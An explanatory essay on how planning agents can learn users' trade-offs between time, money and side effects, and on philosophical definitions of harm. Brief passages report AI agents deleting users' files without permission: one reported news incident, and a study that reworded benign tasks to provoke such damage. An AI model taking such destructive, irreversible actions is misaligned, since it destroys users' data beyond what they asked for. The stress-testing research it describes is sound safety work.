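# How planning agents can learn a user's preferences over time, cost and side effects, and why users differ about harm

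## Choosing among plans that reach the same goal

A planning agent is a program or robot that chooses a sequence of actions, called a plan, to reach a goal a person has given it. When actions have uncertain outcomes, researchers speak of a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation that might come up. Planning agents route delivery trucks, schedule spacecraft observations, book business trips and, now that language models can operate computers, tidy people's files. Most goals have more than one plan that reaches them, and these plans differ in how long they take, how much money they cost and what else they change along the way. An attribute is a feature on which someone might compare plans, such as hours taken, money spent or files lost.

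The goal alone cannot determine which plan to use, because every plan that reaches it satisfies it equally well. If the goal is to have 50 gigabytes of free disk space, any plan that ends with that much space will do. But the person who set the goal usually prefers some of these plans to others. Weld and Etzioni (1994) wrote in *The First Law of Robotics* that "not all ways of satisfying a human order are equally good". They imagined a software robot with orders to bring disk use below 90%. It succeeds, but its owner then finds that it deleted irreplaceable documents without first copying them to tape.

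The loss of those documents is a side effect. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) defines a side effect as any real-world change that carrying out the plan causes and the goal did not explicitly prescribe. The definition is deliberately neutral. A side effect can be welcome, trivial or ruinous, and whether it is a harm depends on who is judging and what they compare the outcome with.

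### Four ways to free space on a laptop

Suppose a user asks an agent to free space on a nearly full laptop, and the agent finds four plans that would work.

| Plan | Hours | Money | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: delete old files | 0.1 | $0 | 200 files without a copy are lost |
| B: compress files | 6 | $0 | none |
| C: move files to paid cloud storage | 1 | $30 | an outside company holds the files |
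| D: fit a new drive | 24 | $80 | none |

The hours run from the request until the space is free. "None" is a slight simplification, since compression alters the files and a new drive alters the laptop, and both changes count under a strict reading of the definition. The example leaves them out because few people would pay anything to avoid them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, lists money and time spent among the side effects of an action. They are kept separate here because users trade them against the other changes.

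If the user prefers to wait less and pay less, the agent can drop plan D, fitting a drive, without knowing the user's priorities. Compressing the files takes 18 hours less, costs $80 less and has no worse side effect. Plan D is dominated, meaning some other plan is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one.

Removing dominated plans usually still leaves several to choose from. *Planning with Partial Preference Models* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2011) gives an example with seven plans, each described by its time and cost: (4, 25), (6, 22), (7, 15), (8, 20), (10, 12), (11, 14) and (12, 5). The plan at (7, 15) dominates the one at (8, 20), and (10, 12) dominates (11, 14), which leaves five. Which of these is best depends on how much cost the user would accept to save a unit of time. If that figure is below 2, the slow, cheap plan at (12, 5) is best. Between 2 and about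 3.3, the best plan is (7, 15), and above that it is the fast, expensive one at (4, 25). No plan dominates (6, 22) or (10, 12), but at every rate of exchange one of the other three is better.

Which plans are dominated depends on which attributes the agent tracks. If the laptop table had no side-effect column, plan A would dominate all the others, because it is the fastest and no plan is cheaper. An agent that recorded only hours and dollars would therefore discard B, C and D as inferior and delete the files, without any question about trade-offs arising.

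Ha and Haddawy (2013), in *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models*, proved that a plan at least as good on each attribute is at least as good overall if the user's valuation is a weighted sum of scores on the attributes. Without that assumption, this can fail when outcomes are uncertain. In their two-attribute example, the overall value is the product of the two scores. One plan scores 1 and 0, or 0 and 1, with equal chances, so it averages 1/2 on each attribute. A second plan averages only 5/12 on each, but half the time it scores 1/3 on both. The first plan's product is always zero, while the second's averages 1/18. A user who needs some of both attributes should take the second plan, even though it averages less on each. In the laptop example, the outcomes are certain and the valuation is a sum, so it is safe to drop D.

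### Adding up time, money and side effects

To choose among A, B and C the agent needs a common unit. The simplest is dollars. Let the value of time be the money a user would pay to save one hour. A plan's loss, where lower is better, is then:

loss = value of time × hours + money + the dollar value the user puts on the side effect

Nguyen and colleagues write the first two terms as w × time + (1 − w) × cost, with a weight w between 0 and 1. This ranks plans in the same order, because dividing by 1 − w gives time a price of w/(1 − w) per hour. If an hour is worth $10, w is 10/11.

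Suppose three users all value an hour at $10, so time and money together come to $1 for A, $60 for B, $40 for C and $320 for D. Ana minds neither side effect. Carla would pay $500 to keep the 200 files and does not care who stores them. Ben would also pay $500 to keep the files, plus $50 to keep them off an outside company's servers.

| Plan | Time and money | Ana's loss | Carla's loss | Ben's loss |
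|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: delete | $1 | **$1** | $501 | $501 |
| B: compress | $60 | $60 | $60 | **$60** |
| C: cloud storage | $40 | $40 | **$40** | $90 |
| D: new drive | $320 | $320 | $320 | $320 |

Deletion is the best plan for Ana, cloud storage for Carla and compression for Ben, although they made the same request on the same laptop and agree about what an hour is worth. An agent that always chose C would cost Ana $39 more than her best plan and Ben $30 more than his. An agent that always deleted would suit Ana but cost the other two over $400 each. People like Ana may also be rare. According to *Deletion Considered Harmful* (2025), a study of how people manage their personal files, users are typically unwilling to let software delete files for them because deletion is final.

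So the agent has to find out how much the user values time, which side effects matter to them, and how much. The first table contains none of this. The agent can inspect the disk to establish that 200 files would disappear under plan A, but the $500 value of that loss depends on Carla.

The value a user places on time can change the choice by itself. If Carla valued an hour at $5, compression (plan B) would cost her $30 and cloud storage (plan C) $35, so B would be her best plan. Her choice switches at $6 an hour, when the five hours that C saves are worth its $30 fee.

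The agent can often manage with rough figures. At $10 an hour, Carla prefers cloud storage to deletion as long as the files are worth more than $39 to her, so the agent doesn't need to know whether they are worth $500 or $5,000. Ben's dislike of outside servers affects the choice between B and C only if it exceeds $20, the difference between them in time and money. Nguyen and colleagues observe that users find it hard to state an exact trade-off and much easier to say that one attribute matters more than another, as when a business traveller cares far more about the length of a flight than its price. Ha and Haddawy's system first eliminates every plan it can prove inferior, and only then asks the user about trade-offs, choosing its questions based on the plans that remain.

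### From request to specification

Before an agent can search for plans, it needs a specification, meaning the conditions on a plan that someone has written down or the agent has drawn from the user's request. For older planners, a person wrote the specification in a formal language, listing the available actions, the starting state, the goal and, optionally, a formula for ranking plans. A language-model agent starts from a request in ordinary words. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) describes two main lines of research on how the agent proceeds. In one, it plans the actions directly, and in the other, it translates the request into a formal description that a separate planner solves.

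The usual formal language is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. In *PDDL2.1*, Fox and Long (2011) describe the version they designed for the 2002 planning competition, which introduced the ranking formula as a "plan metric". They point out that the same starting state and goal can have entirely different best plans under different metrics, as with Ana, Ben and Carla. A metric can refer only to quantities that the model of the world tracks. In one of Fox and Long's examples, a car and a truck drive between European cities, and a planner can minimise fuel but not distance, because the model doesn't include distance. Similarly, no metric can protect files without copies if the model has no entry for them. Even a well-written metric might go unused during the search. Many planners in the competition found some plan that reached the goal and only then used the metric to score it.

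Writing all this by hand was laborious, but Klassen and colleagues note that when people built the model and the goal together, the goal tended to specify exactly which parts of the modelled situation should change and which should not. Someone setting a goal for a model learned from data may not know what the model contains. An untrained user may also expect the software to fill gaps in the goal with common sense, as another person would.

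Language models can now reliably translate goals from ordinary language. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, gave six models goals that video game testers had written informally, and all six produced correct PDDL more than 92% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, since superseded, reached 96%. Some of the remaining errors came from ambiguous wording and some from limits in the model of the game. But even a correct translation of "free some space on my laptop" can't be used to choose among the four plans, because they all satisfy that goal.

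*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified when its words and the available context are together insufficient to determine a single intended sequence of actions. Ambiguous language is one cause, but "free some space" is clear English and still underspecified. If Carla had mentioned that morning that she was moving her old files to the cloud, that context might have made the same words sufficient.

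OpenAI tries to add the missing conditions to the specification before the agent acts. Its rules require the model and the user to share an understanding of which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, how to handle trade-offs between them where relevant, and when the model must stop and check. The rules suggest recording this in a form with fields for permitted tools, a latest finishing time, a maximum cost and free-text details. Such limits can help, but a 12-hour deadline and a $50 budget would rule out only plan D, which was already out of contention, and would leave the choice among A, B and C open. Someone would have to anticipate any condition about lost files or outside servers and write it in the free-text field.

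In practice, much of this is left to the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company expects its models to fill in the details of underspecified instructions while carefully controlling side effects. They do not always succeed. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that a coding agent deleted almost all the files on technology investor Matt Shumer's Mac after he gave it full access. According to eWeek, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 had warned that the model could assume an action was permitted unless someone had explicitly prohibited it. A model that assumes this would treat a user's silence about old files as permission to carry out plan A.

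*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence. The researchers used a program to reword harmless computer tasks, up to ten times each, until an agent did damage, while keeping the wording realistic and free of any harmful request. They then sorted the successful rewordings, 437 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 87 for Claude 4.5 Opus, by what had gone wrong. In one recurring pattern, the agent received a vague request to clean up and deleted far too much. Because the program was designed to find failures, the counts don't measure how often ordinary users encounter them. The results do show that these agents did not reliably preserve data when the instruction only implied that they should.

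Standard tests tend to miss the problem. *AcCoRD* (2026) observes that most benchmarks for agents, including the widely used WebShop and WebArena, assume that the user's first instruction contains the goal and every relevant preference. *Beyond expert users* (2026) tested five language models on finding and recommending items from a catalogue. All five scored highly when they had the user's full preferences from the start, but none matched those scores when they had to learn the preferences through conversation.

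## What counts as harm, and why users disagree

Calling a side effect a harm means saying that it leaves someone worse off than in some other situation, called the baseline. People rarely say which baseline they are using, so two users can agree about everything an agent did and still disagree about whether it harmed anyone.

Some philosophers define harm without a baseline. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, quote one such definition, which says that harming people means causing them pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death. They object that someone who steals half of a lottery winner's prize has arguably harmed the winner, who is still rich and has none of these troubles. The theft counts as harm only if we compare the winner's situation with having the whole prize. Ben's complaint about the laptop plan that uses cloud storage is similar. He would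 suffer no pain or illness if an outside company held his files, but he would still pay $50 to avoid it.

### Four baselines for the cloud plan

Cloud storage has a loss of $90 for Ben, and whether it harms him depends on the comparison.

He might compare the result with his laptop as it was before he asked. He is worse off in one respect, because an outside company now has his files and none did before. Overall he is better off if the free space is worth more than $90 to him. Richens and colleagues discuss an account of this type, in which people are harmed when they lose some quantity of a basic good. Its weakness is that it doesn't link the loss to a cause. If one investor loses money through her assistant's mistake and another loses the same amount when the market falls, both have suffered the same harm, and the account gives no way to hold the assistant responsible for only the first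 loss.

Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing fixes this. On a laptop, over about an hour, the two baselines are usually the same. But suppose Ben's employer had scheduled a backup program to copy the same files to an outside company that night. That company would have had them by morning whatever the agent did, so on this baseline the cloud plan did not expose them. This baseline can also understate harm. If the disk was about to fill up and crash the laptop, almost any plan would look harmless compared with doing nothing, perhaps even deleting the files.

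Comparing a plan with the best alternative sets a higher standard. Compression would have cost Ben $60, so cloud storage leaves him $30 worse off than he could have been. Carla is no worse off, because cloud storage is her best plan. But under this baseline, every plan except the best one is a harm. Compression would count as harming Carla by $20, even though her files would stay where they were and nobody else would see them. Richens and colleagues make the same point about medicine. When a drug helps a patient less than another would have, doctors normally call it less effective, and they call it harmful only if the patient does worse than with no treatment.

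Finally, Ben might compare the result with what he was entitled to expect. If his employer forbids outside storage and the agent had access to that rule, he can say the agent wronged him, however useful the free space is. If he agreed to cloud storage when he installed the agent, he may still dislike the result but has weaker grounds for complaint. This baseline depends on promises, rules and customs, so inspecting the disk can't establish it.

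Designers of software that limits side effects face the same choice. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) describe methods that penalise an agent according to how far it moves the world from a baseline state. They report that agents trained this way behave differently depending on which baseline the designer picks. One of the methods takes no account of what people want, so it may penalise welcome changes as well as unwelcome ones.

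### The counterfactual account and its main objections

The leading philosophical definition of harm, the counterfactual comparative account, holds that an action harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it. Read literally, this account uses the do-nothing baseline.

The account has well-known problems. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) quotes the philosopher Bradley, who considers the whole notion of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wants to replace it with better-behaved notions. The paper concentrates on two objections that Bradley regards as very serious.

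One objection is that the account can't distinguish harming someone from failing to benefit them. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him, which seems wrong. The usual reply is that we should compare Robin's situation with what he could reasonably expect, and he had no reason to expect golf clubs. If he were Batman's caddy and had received a new set at the start of every season, the claim that Batman harmed him would be more plausible.

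The other objection is preemption, where one cause acts just before another that would have had the same effect. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before his body is hit by a cannonball that would have killed him. He would have been no better off without the heart attack, so the account implies that the heart attack didn't harm him. Ben's backup program raises a milder version of this problem.

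Both groups of researchers handle preemption with tools from the study of causation. Beckers and colleagues use a test that can hold some facts as they actually were. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead from a heart attack. If we keep the fact that the cannonball did not kill him but remove the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death. Richens and colleagues ignore some of the routes by which an action has its effects. If Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have, they consider what would have happened if neither had robbed him. Bob would still have his property, so Alice harmed him.

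This works, but it requires a moral judgement. Richens and colleagues give two stories with identical equations. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to rescue him, shoots him so that he dies quickly. They think that, intuitively, Alice harmed Bob by robbing him but not by shooting him. They get both answers by ignoring Eve's response in the robbery but counting it in the shooting. Since the equations are the same, only a view about which effects matter morally can justify treating the cases differently.

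### Two formal definitions, and the default each one needs

Richens and colleagues turn the counterfactual account into a quantity that software can calculate. It requires a causal model of the situation, a measure of how good each outcome is for the user, and a default action to compare with. The harm is then:

harm = average of max(0, value under the default action − value under the actual action)

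The average is over what might have happened under the default, given what did happen. Because the formula takes the larger of zero and the difference, cases where the default would have been worse don't offset cases where it would have been better. Benefit is the same formula with the subtraction reversed. Expected benefit minus expected harm provably always equals the gain in expected value over the default.

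Their opening example shows why one might separate the two. Half of the patients with a disease die without treatment. A gentle drug cures 60% of them and has no effect on the rest. A drastic drug cures 80% and kills 20%. Survival is 80% with either drug. Compared with no treatment, the gentle drug does no harm because it never kills anyone, while the drastic drug has a harm of 10% because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered untreated. The drastic drug also has a larger benefit, 40% compared with 30%, so both drugs raise survival by 30 points.

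If the default is the drastic drug, the gentle drug is no longer harmless, even though the drugs and the patients are the same. Some patients who die after taking the gentle drug would have lived on the drastic one.

In the laptop example, the outcomes are certain, so harm can be calculated by subtraction. With compression as the default, cloud storage harms Ben by $30. With deletion as the default, cloud storage does him no harm and benefits him by $411, because deletion would have cost him $501. An agent whose maker had quietly set deletion as the default could report that none of its other plans harms Ben.

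Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default and regard the freedom to choose it as a strength. They argue that the wording of a question usually implies one. Someone who asks whether a drug is dangerous is comparing it with no treatment. When a doctor neglects to give a patient the standard drug, the natural comparison is with giving it. If a passer-by with no duty of care doesn't give the drug, the natural default is no treatment, so the passer-by has done no harm in this sense, though failing to help may still be wrong.

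Beckers and colleagues use a default utility, a level of well-being that counts as normal for the person in that situation. An action harms someone if the person ends up below the default and choosing that action over some alternative caused this outcome instead of a better one. If Ben could expect to lose no more than $60, cloud storage harms him, because it costs him $90 and compression would have cost less. If he could expect to lose $100, it doesn't harm him. Cloud storage doesn't harm Carla under any default, because none of the other plans would have served her better.

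Beckers and colleagues illustrate the default with a customer who leaves no tip. In the United States, waiters depend on tips and almost always receive them, so the default includes the tip and the customer has harmed the waiter. In a European country where waiters don't expect a tip, the same behaviour is harmless, even if the events and the waiter's preferences are identical. They don't give a method for choosing the default because, they argue, many factors go into it and reasonable people will disagree, as they do about whether a doctor who ends the life of a patient in great pain has harmed that patient.

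Whether an action counts as harm also depends on which alternatives are considered. A self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead, with eight seconds to impact. Its rules allow the driver ten seconds to take over, so it steers into the safety fence without alerting him, and he is injured. Hitting the stationary car would have injured him more. If those were the only two options, the manufacturer can argue that the self-driving car harmed the driver but that the harm was justified. The definition of "strict harm" excludes cases like this, where the alternative would have turned out worse. The driver insists that he could have steered around the stationary car if he had been alerted. If the model includes that option and he is right, the car's action counts as strict harm. A planning agent compares only the plans it has found, so one that had not found compression would identify no better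 alternative for Ben than cloud storage.

Each group has found cases that the other's definition handles badly. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes a drug and sets off a rare allergic reaction far worse than the illness. If the default is to follow the guidelines, and the doctor followed them, the default matches what the doctor did, so the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues answer that the comparison in this case should be with no treatment. In their own counterexample, a thief takes money from Bob's account, and a sympathetic colleague then gives Bob the same amount. If the default is what Bob had before the theft, he isn't below it, so the theft counts as harmless. For the theft to count as harm, the default would have to be higher than anything Bob ever had, and it would rise with the size of the theft.

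The definition based on a default action is easier to use for choosing among plans. It measures harm in the same units as the user's other preferences, and it can handle continuous choices such as the dose of a drug. Checking the default-utility definition is intractable for large models, although Beckers and colleagues expect models to be small in practice. But an agent can't apply either definition until someone has chosen a default, and two users may choose different defaults.

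### Why users disagree

Saisubramanian and colleagues represent a side effect with two functions. One gives the probability that the effect occurs when the agent takes a given course of action in a given environment. The other gives the penalty for the effect, which depends on how tolerant the user is. Investigating the environment improves the agent's estimate of the probability but not of the penalty. This separation helps to sort disagreements about harm, which have at least five sources.

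Users sometimes disagree about harm only because their circumstances differ. Ana would pay nothing to keep the 200 files, perhaps because she has copies on a drive in her desk. Asking whether she has a backup would settle this. Circumstances can also differ between populations. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar describe how a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea mistook the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor for dust and sucked it in. The problem came to light only once the robots were in use in Asia. Nobody wants a vacuum cleaner to seize their hair, but the risk is small in a home where everyone sleeps in a bed.

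Users may also have different amounts at stake. Two people without backups might each lose 200 files, but one loses old installers and the other loses the only photographs of a parent. The agent can narrow down how much the loss would matter by looking at the file types or asking what the files are for, but this won't give it an exact figure.

Differences in values can remain when the facts and the stakes are the same. Suppose Ben and Carla both know who owns the storage company, where its servers are and how it encrypts the data. Ben may still object to handing his private papers to a company, whether or not anyone reads them. But it would be a mistake to assume too early that an objection comes from values, because some people with the same complaint overestimate the risk and would drop it on learning that the company can't read the files. Giving users the relevant facts and asking again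 is an easy way to tell which kind of objection they have.

Users who agree on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be can still differ in how much risk they tolerate. Suppose there is an estimated 1% chance that the storage company will leak the files, and both users say a leak would cost them $500. The average loss is $5, but one user might pay $5 to avoid the risk and the other $50. Better evidence can correct the 1% estimate, but the users' difference in risk tolerance is not a factual error that evidence could correct.

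Dislike of risk is also easy to confuse with dislike of harm. Richens and colleagues imagine that Alice has invested $80 and expects an average return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, whatever weight it gives to variance. With enough weight, it cancels the investment, which costs Alice $20 on average. An assistant that penalises harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, never lowers her expected return. A user who says "be careful with my money" could want the assistant to avoid risk or to avoid harm, and these call for different behaviour.

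Users may also judge harm against different baselines. Beckers and colleagues describe a hospital system that reads brain scans more accurately than people do overall but misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family and the hospital can agree that a human would probably have caught it and still disagree about harm, because the family compares the outcome with a human diagnosis and the hospital compares it with what could have happened under the best available policy. Facts such as what the hospital told its patients have some bearing on the disagreement, but which comparison ought to count is not a factual question. What would have happened otherwise is a matter of fact, but it has to be inferred from a causal model because nobody can observe the same patient under both diagnoses.

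An agent that knows only how much a user minds a side effect can misjudge the user later, because the same level of concern can have different reasons. If Ana doesn't mind losing the files because she has a backup, she will mind much more as soon as the backup drive fails, but if she doesn't care about the files, the failure won't change how she feels.

### Properties of side effects

The overview by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar lists seven properties on which side effects differ.

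| Property | Possible values | On the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | mild to safety-critical | losing the files costs Ana nothing and Carla $500 |
| Reversibility | reversible or irreversible | a user can unpack compressed files but can't recover deleted ones without a copy |
| Avoidability | avoidable or unavoidable | compression frees the space without losing or exposing files |
| Frequency | common or rare | an agent that tidies every week may seldom come across files without copies |
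| Stochasticity | deterministic or probabilistic | deletion always removes the files, while a storage company may never leak them |
| Observability | full, partial or none | the agent can see the disk but not the backup drive in a desk |
| Exclusivity | prevents the task or not | losing old files doesn't stop the space from becoming free |

Several of these depend on the user as well as the action. Deleting a file is reversible if the user has a backup. If the user's employer bans compression software, buying a new drive may be the only way to avoid exposing or losing files. Reversing an effect may also require someone other than the agent. For example, a robot's mark on a wall is reversible only because a person can repaint the wall.

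Saisubramanian and colleagues also distinguish seeing an effect from recognising that it is unwelcome. A robot's camera may record a scratch the robot left on a wall, even though nothing in the robot's model marks scratches as bad. Side effects are relatively easy to spot when they prevent the agent from completing its task. They are harder to spot when the agent reaches its goal and reports success, as it would after deleting Carla's files.

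Their comparison covers ten methods for limiting side effects. Eight deal only with deterministic effects, and the other two don't distinguish these from effects that may or may not happen. Little of this research specifically addresses uncertain effects, where users' different tolerance of risk matters.

Another kind of side effect changes what people know or believe, and it is easy to overlook because nothing breaks or goes missing. If a household robot rearranges the kitchen cupboards, for example, the owner won't know where anything is. Klassen, Muise and McIlraith discuss these epistemic side effects in *Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences*. The cloud plan could have one too, if Carla later looks for a file in its old folder and concludes that it has gone. Ben's objection to the cloud plan is also partly epistemic, since he cares about what other people could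 find out. Klassen and colleagues give the related example of someone who changes a bank password and prefers that nobody else know the new one.

Their method lets a designer ask for plans that leave people with true beliefs, or that leave them unaware of something. An ordinary planner then searches for the plan that satisfies as many of these preferences as it can. Keeping people informed lengthened the plan from 5 actions to 6 in the smallest test problem, and from 7 to 32 in the largest, where eight agents passed secrets around. The 32-action plan satisfied 60 of the 128 preferences for true beliefs. The maximum was 64, because nobody can believe both a statement and its opposite. Whether the 25 extra actions are worth it depends on how much the user minds other people being misinformed. On the laptop, a single message telling Carla where her files went would probably be enough.

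### What people tolerate and what they would pay

In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021) give evidence of how much users differ. They surveyed people about unwelcome but not dangerous side effects of a household robot and a self-driving car. They recruited 500 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace for a preliminary questionnaire and invited 300 of them, all over 30, to the main survey. After discarding incomplete responses and any that took less than a minute, they had 180 responses for each machine.

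About 77% of users would tolerate the robot's side effects, such as spraying water on a wall while cleaning the floor. For the car, 88% would tolerate a bumpy ride from driving fast through potholes, but only 57% would tolerate sudden braking at stop signs. An agent that assumed everyone tolerates sudden braking would be wrong about 43% of users.

The respondents also rated their tolerance from 1 to 5. The averages were close to the middle, at 3.06 for the robot and 3.17 for the car, but individual scores varied widely. The margins of error that Saisubramanian and Zilberstein report imply standard deviations of roughly 1.35 for the robot and 1.14 for the car. If every score had been equally common, the standard deviation would have been 1.41, so opinions about the robot were nearly that spread out.

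Many were also willing to do something about the side effects. Three quarters would put a protective sheet on the surface the robot was splashing, and 64% of those would pay $10 for it if the manufacturer didn't supply one, or a little under half of all respondents. More than 90% would install a sensor that slows the car before potholes, and 62% would buy it for $50. About half said the side effects didn't affect their trust in the machine. Another 34% for the robot and 43% for the car said their trust might suffer if the problems continued.

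These people were responding to written descriptions, which limits what their answers show about an agent's plans. Ratings like these are good evidence that people differ and of which side effects they find worse, but they don't show why. A low tolerance for water on the wall could come from delicate wallpaper, a strong dislike of mess or an expectation that a new robot should work properly. A five-point score also can't be converted into hours or dollars, so an agent can't put it into a formula for loss. And respondents already know from the description what went wrong, whereas Carla may not discover that her files are gone until months after approving a plan to "remove old items".

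The same limits apply when people rate how harmful a chatbot's answer is. Every rater can see offensive words, but the harm in a plan to delete files over two years old depends mostly on facts outside the text, such as whether copies exist and what the files mean to their owner. Raters who don't know these facts have to guess, and some of their disagreement will come from their guesses. A survey's wording may also suggest a baseline, as Richens and colleagues found with questions about drugs, so two versions could get different answers about the same plan.

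Medical researchers have put prices on side effects by asking people to choose between treatments that differ on several attributes at once. *Willingness to pay to avoid metastatic breast cancer treatment side effects* estimated what respondents would pay per year for an equally effective treatment with fewer side effects. The largest sums were $3,894 to avoid diarrhoea so severe that they couldn't leave the house, $3,479 to avoid going into hospital with an infection and $3,211 to avoid nausea so severe that they couldn't eat. They would pay $2,764 to avoid tingling in the hands and feet that interfered with daily activities. Most of these descriptions are about what a person could no longer do, which suggests one reason why the same symptom would matter more to some people than to others. A violinist, for example, has more to lose from tingling fingers than most people do. The published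 figures are averages, though, so they don't show how much respondents differed.

*Patient Preferences for Post‐Radical Cystectomy Treatment in Muscle‐Invasive Bladder Cancer* used the same approach with 101 people in Japan. It measured how many disease-free years patients would give up for other improvements, which puts time, money and risk on a single scale. They would trade 0.39 years to reduce the chance of serious side effects from 18% to 8%, and 1.92 years to reduce it from 72% to 8%. That is 0.039 and 0.030 years per percentage point, but the confidence intervals are wide enough that the two rates could well be the same, so on average these patients seem to have valued each point of risk about equally. They would also have given up 1.87 years to pay 10,000 yen a year for treatment instead of 650,000, which makes one percentage point of risk worth roughly 10,000 yen a year. An agent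 could use an exchange rate like this as a first guess, but a particular patient may be far from the average.

*Public thresholds for antidepressant effectiveness and adverse drug reaction rates* shows more clearly how widely people differ over side effects. It reports how much an antidepressant would have to improve symptoms of depression before people would accept each of 15 side effects. The average was 15 points on a standard depression scale for loss of appetite and 23.5 for seizures, but for both, at least one person required no improvement and at least one required 34 points. These figures exclude anyone who would refuse the side effect however much the drug helped. For seizures, that was 127 participants, so the average comes from only the 69 who named a figure.

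## Rules for weighing harm against time and money

Some people in the antidepressant study would refuse seizures whatever the benefit, and an agent working for them needs a rule that no saving can override. For the others, it needs a rule that sets how much time or money must be saved to justify a given harm. Planners use both kinds of rule, and a compromise in which the user sets how much extra time and money the agent may spend to reduce harm. The same user can get different plans for the same files, depending on the rule.

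### Strict ranking

A strict ranking puts one consideration above another, and the lower one only decides between plans that tie on the higher one. Researchers call this a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

Weld and Etzioni designed a planner of this kind to prevent accidents like the deleted documents in their example. The user gives it conditions of two types. The command dont-disturb(C) means that no action in the plan may newly violate condition C. For a plan with n actions:

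if W₀ ⊨ C(x), then Wⱼ ⊨ C(x), for every x and every j from 1 to n

W₀ describes the world at the start and Wⱼ describes it after action j. The letter x stands for anything the condition could apply to, such as a file, and ⊨ means that the description on the left makes the statement on the right true. A condition C(x) that protects files with no backup would be "x is on tape or x still exists".

The command restore(C) means that the agent must put things back by the end. If G is the goal:

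if W₀ ⊨ C(x), then Wₙ ⊨ C(x) or G ⊨ ¬C(x), for every x

The rule restore(C(x)) applies only to the final state, and it makes an exception for goals that require C(x) to be false. Under restore(compressed(f)), for example, an agent may unpack old mail files to search them, as long as it compresses them again afterwards.

The dont-disturb conditions outrank the goal, and the goal outranks the restore conditions. The agent must refuse a request to free disk space if the only way is to delete valuable files, but it does a job even if the only way leaves one file uncompressed. The formula's exception for restore conditions is narrower than this ranking because it covers only goals that contradict the condition. But the planner cleans up in a separate phase after finding a safe plan, and it abandons any clean-up goal it can't achieve.

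Both commands use the starting state as the baseline, so the agent doesn't have to repair what was already wrong. If a user wants all his files hidden from others and one is already visible, the agent may leave that one alone. Doing nothing therefore satisfies every dont-disturb condition, so these conditions can never conflict with each other. But no program can always determine whether ordinary requirements to keep something true are consistent with each other.

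Before adding an action to a plan, the planner checks each of the action's effects against every dont-disturb condition and works out when the effect would violate it. For example, a command that deletes the file paper.tex violates the condition above if there is no copy on tape. The planner has four possible responses.

| Response | What the planner does | When deleting paper.tex |
|---|---|---|
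| Disavow | adds the action, because its effect was already true at the start | not possible: the file existed at the start |
| Confront | if the effect occurs only in some circumstances, makes sure they don't hold when the action runs | not possible: deletion always removes the file |
| Evade | makes sure the effect won't break the condition | possible: copy the file to tape first |
| Refuse | leaves the action out and looks for another way to reach the goal | possible, but there may be no other way |

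On the laptop, evading makes the deletion plan much like the cloud plan, because the planner copies the files elsewhere before removing the originals. That would satisfy Carla. Ben would need a second condition to keep his files off outside servers, which would leave compression and the new drive as options. The planner could choose either, because it accepts any plan that reaches the goal and meets the conditions. Ben could wait a day and pay $80 for a drive he didn't need. Weld and Etzioni accepted this limitation because finding the best plan can mean examining all of them, whereas checking an action against the conditions is quick.

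Written conditions are also easy to change from one user to the next. A designer could turn Ben's agent into Ana's by removing two lines. Weld and Etzioni contrast written conditions with reactive agents, which respond to their surroundings without planning ahead. A designer might make a reactive agent safe by carefully engineering its responses, but would have to do so for every goal and rebuild the agent for any user with a different notion of harm.

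Neither dont-disturb nor restore can handle resources that a plan has to use up. Making an omelette means breaking eggs, so a dont-disturb condition on eggs would forbid the omelette, and no agent can restore a broken egg. Weld and Etzioni suggest a further command, min-consume, for using as little of a resource as possible. But they point out that the agent might have to compare every plan to find the one that uses the least, and they leave the problem open. Even min-consume would not determine whether a user would rather spend six hours or $30.

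Later planners still use conditions like these. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz et al., 2022) describes a planner that learns during its search which situations inevitably lead to a forbidden one, so that it can abandon them early.

The best argument for strict ranking is that the agent's valuations may be wrong. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) imagines an AI system that calculates that killing millions of people would produce the most value. The calculation could be right, but it is far more likely that the system has the wrong goals, so a ban on such acts should improve its behaviour. Similarly, an agent that concludes Carla would be better off without 200 irreplaceable files has probably misjudged what they mean to her. The argument depends on people rarely wanting the forbidden act, so it is a poor reason to ban moving files between folders, which people often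 want.

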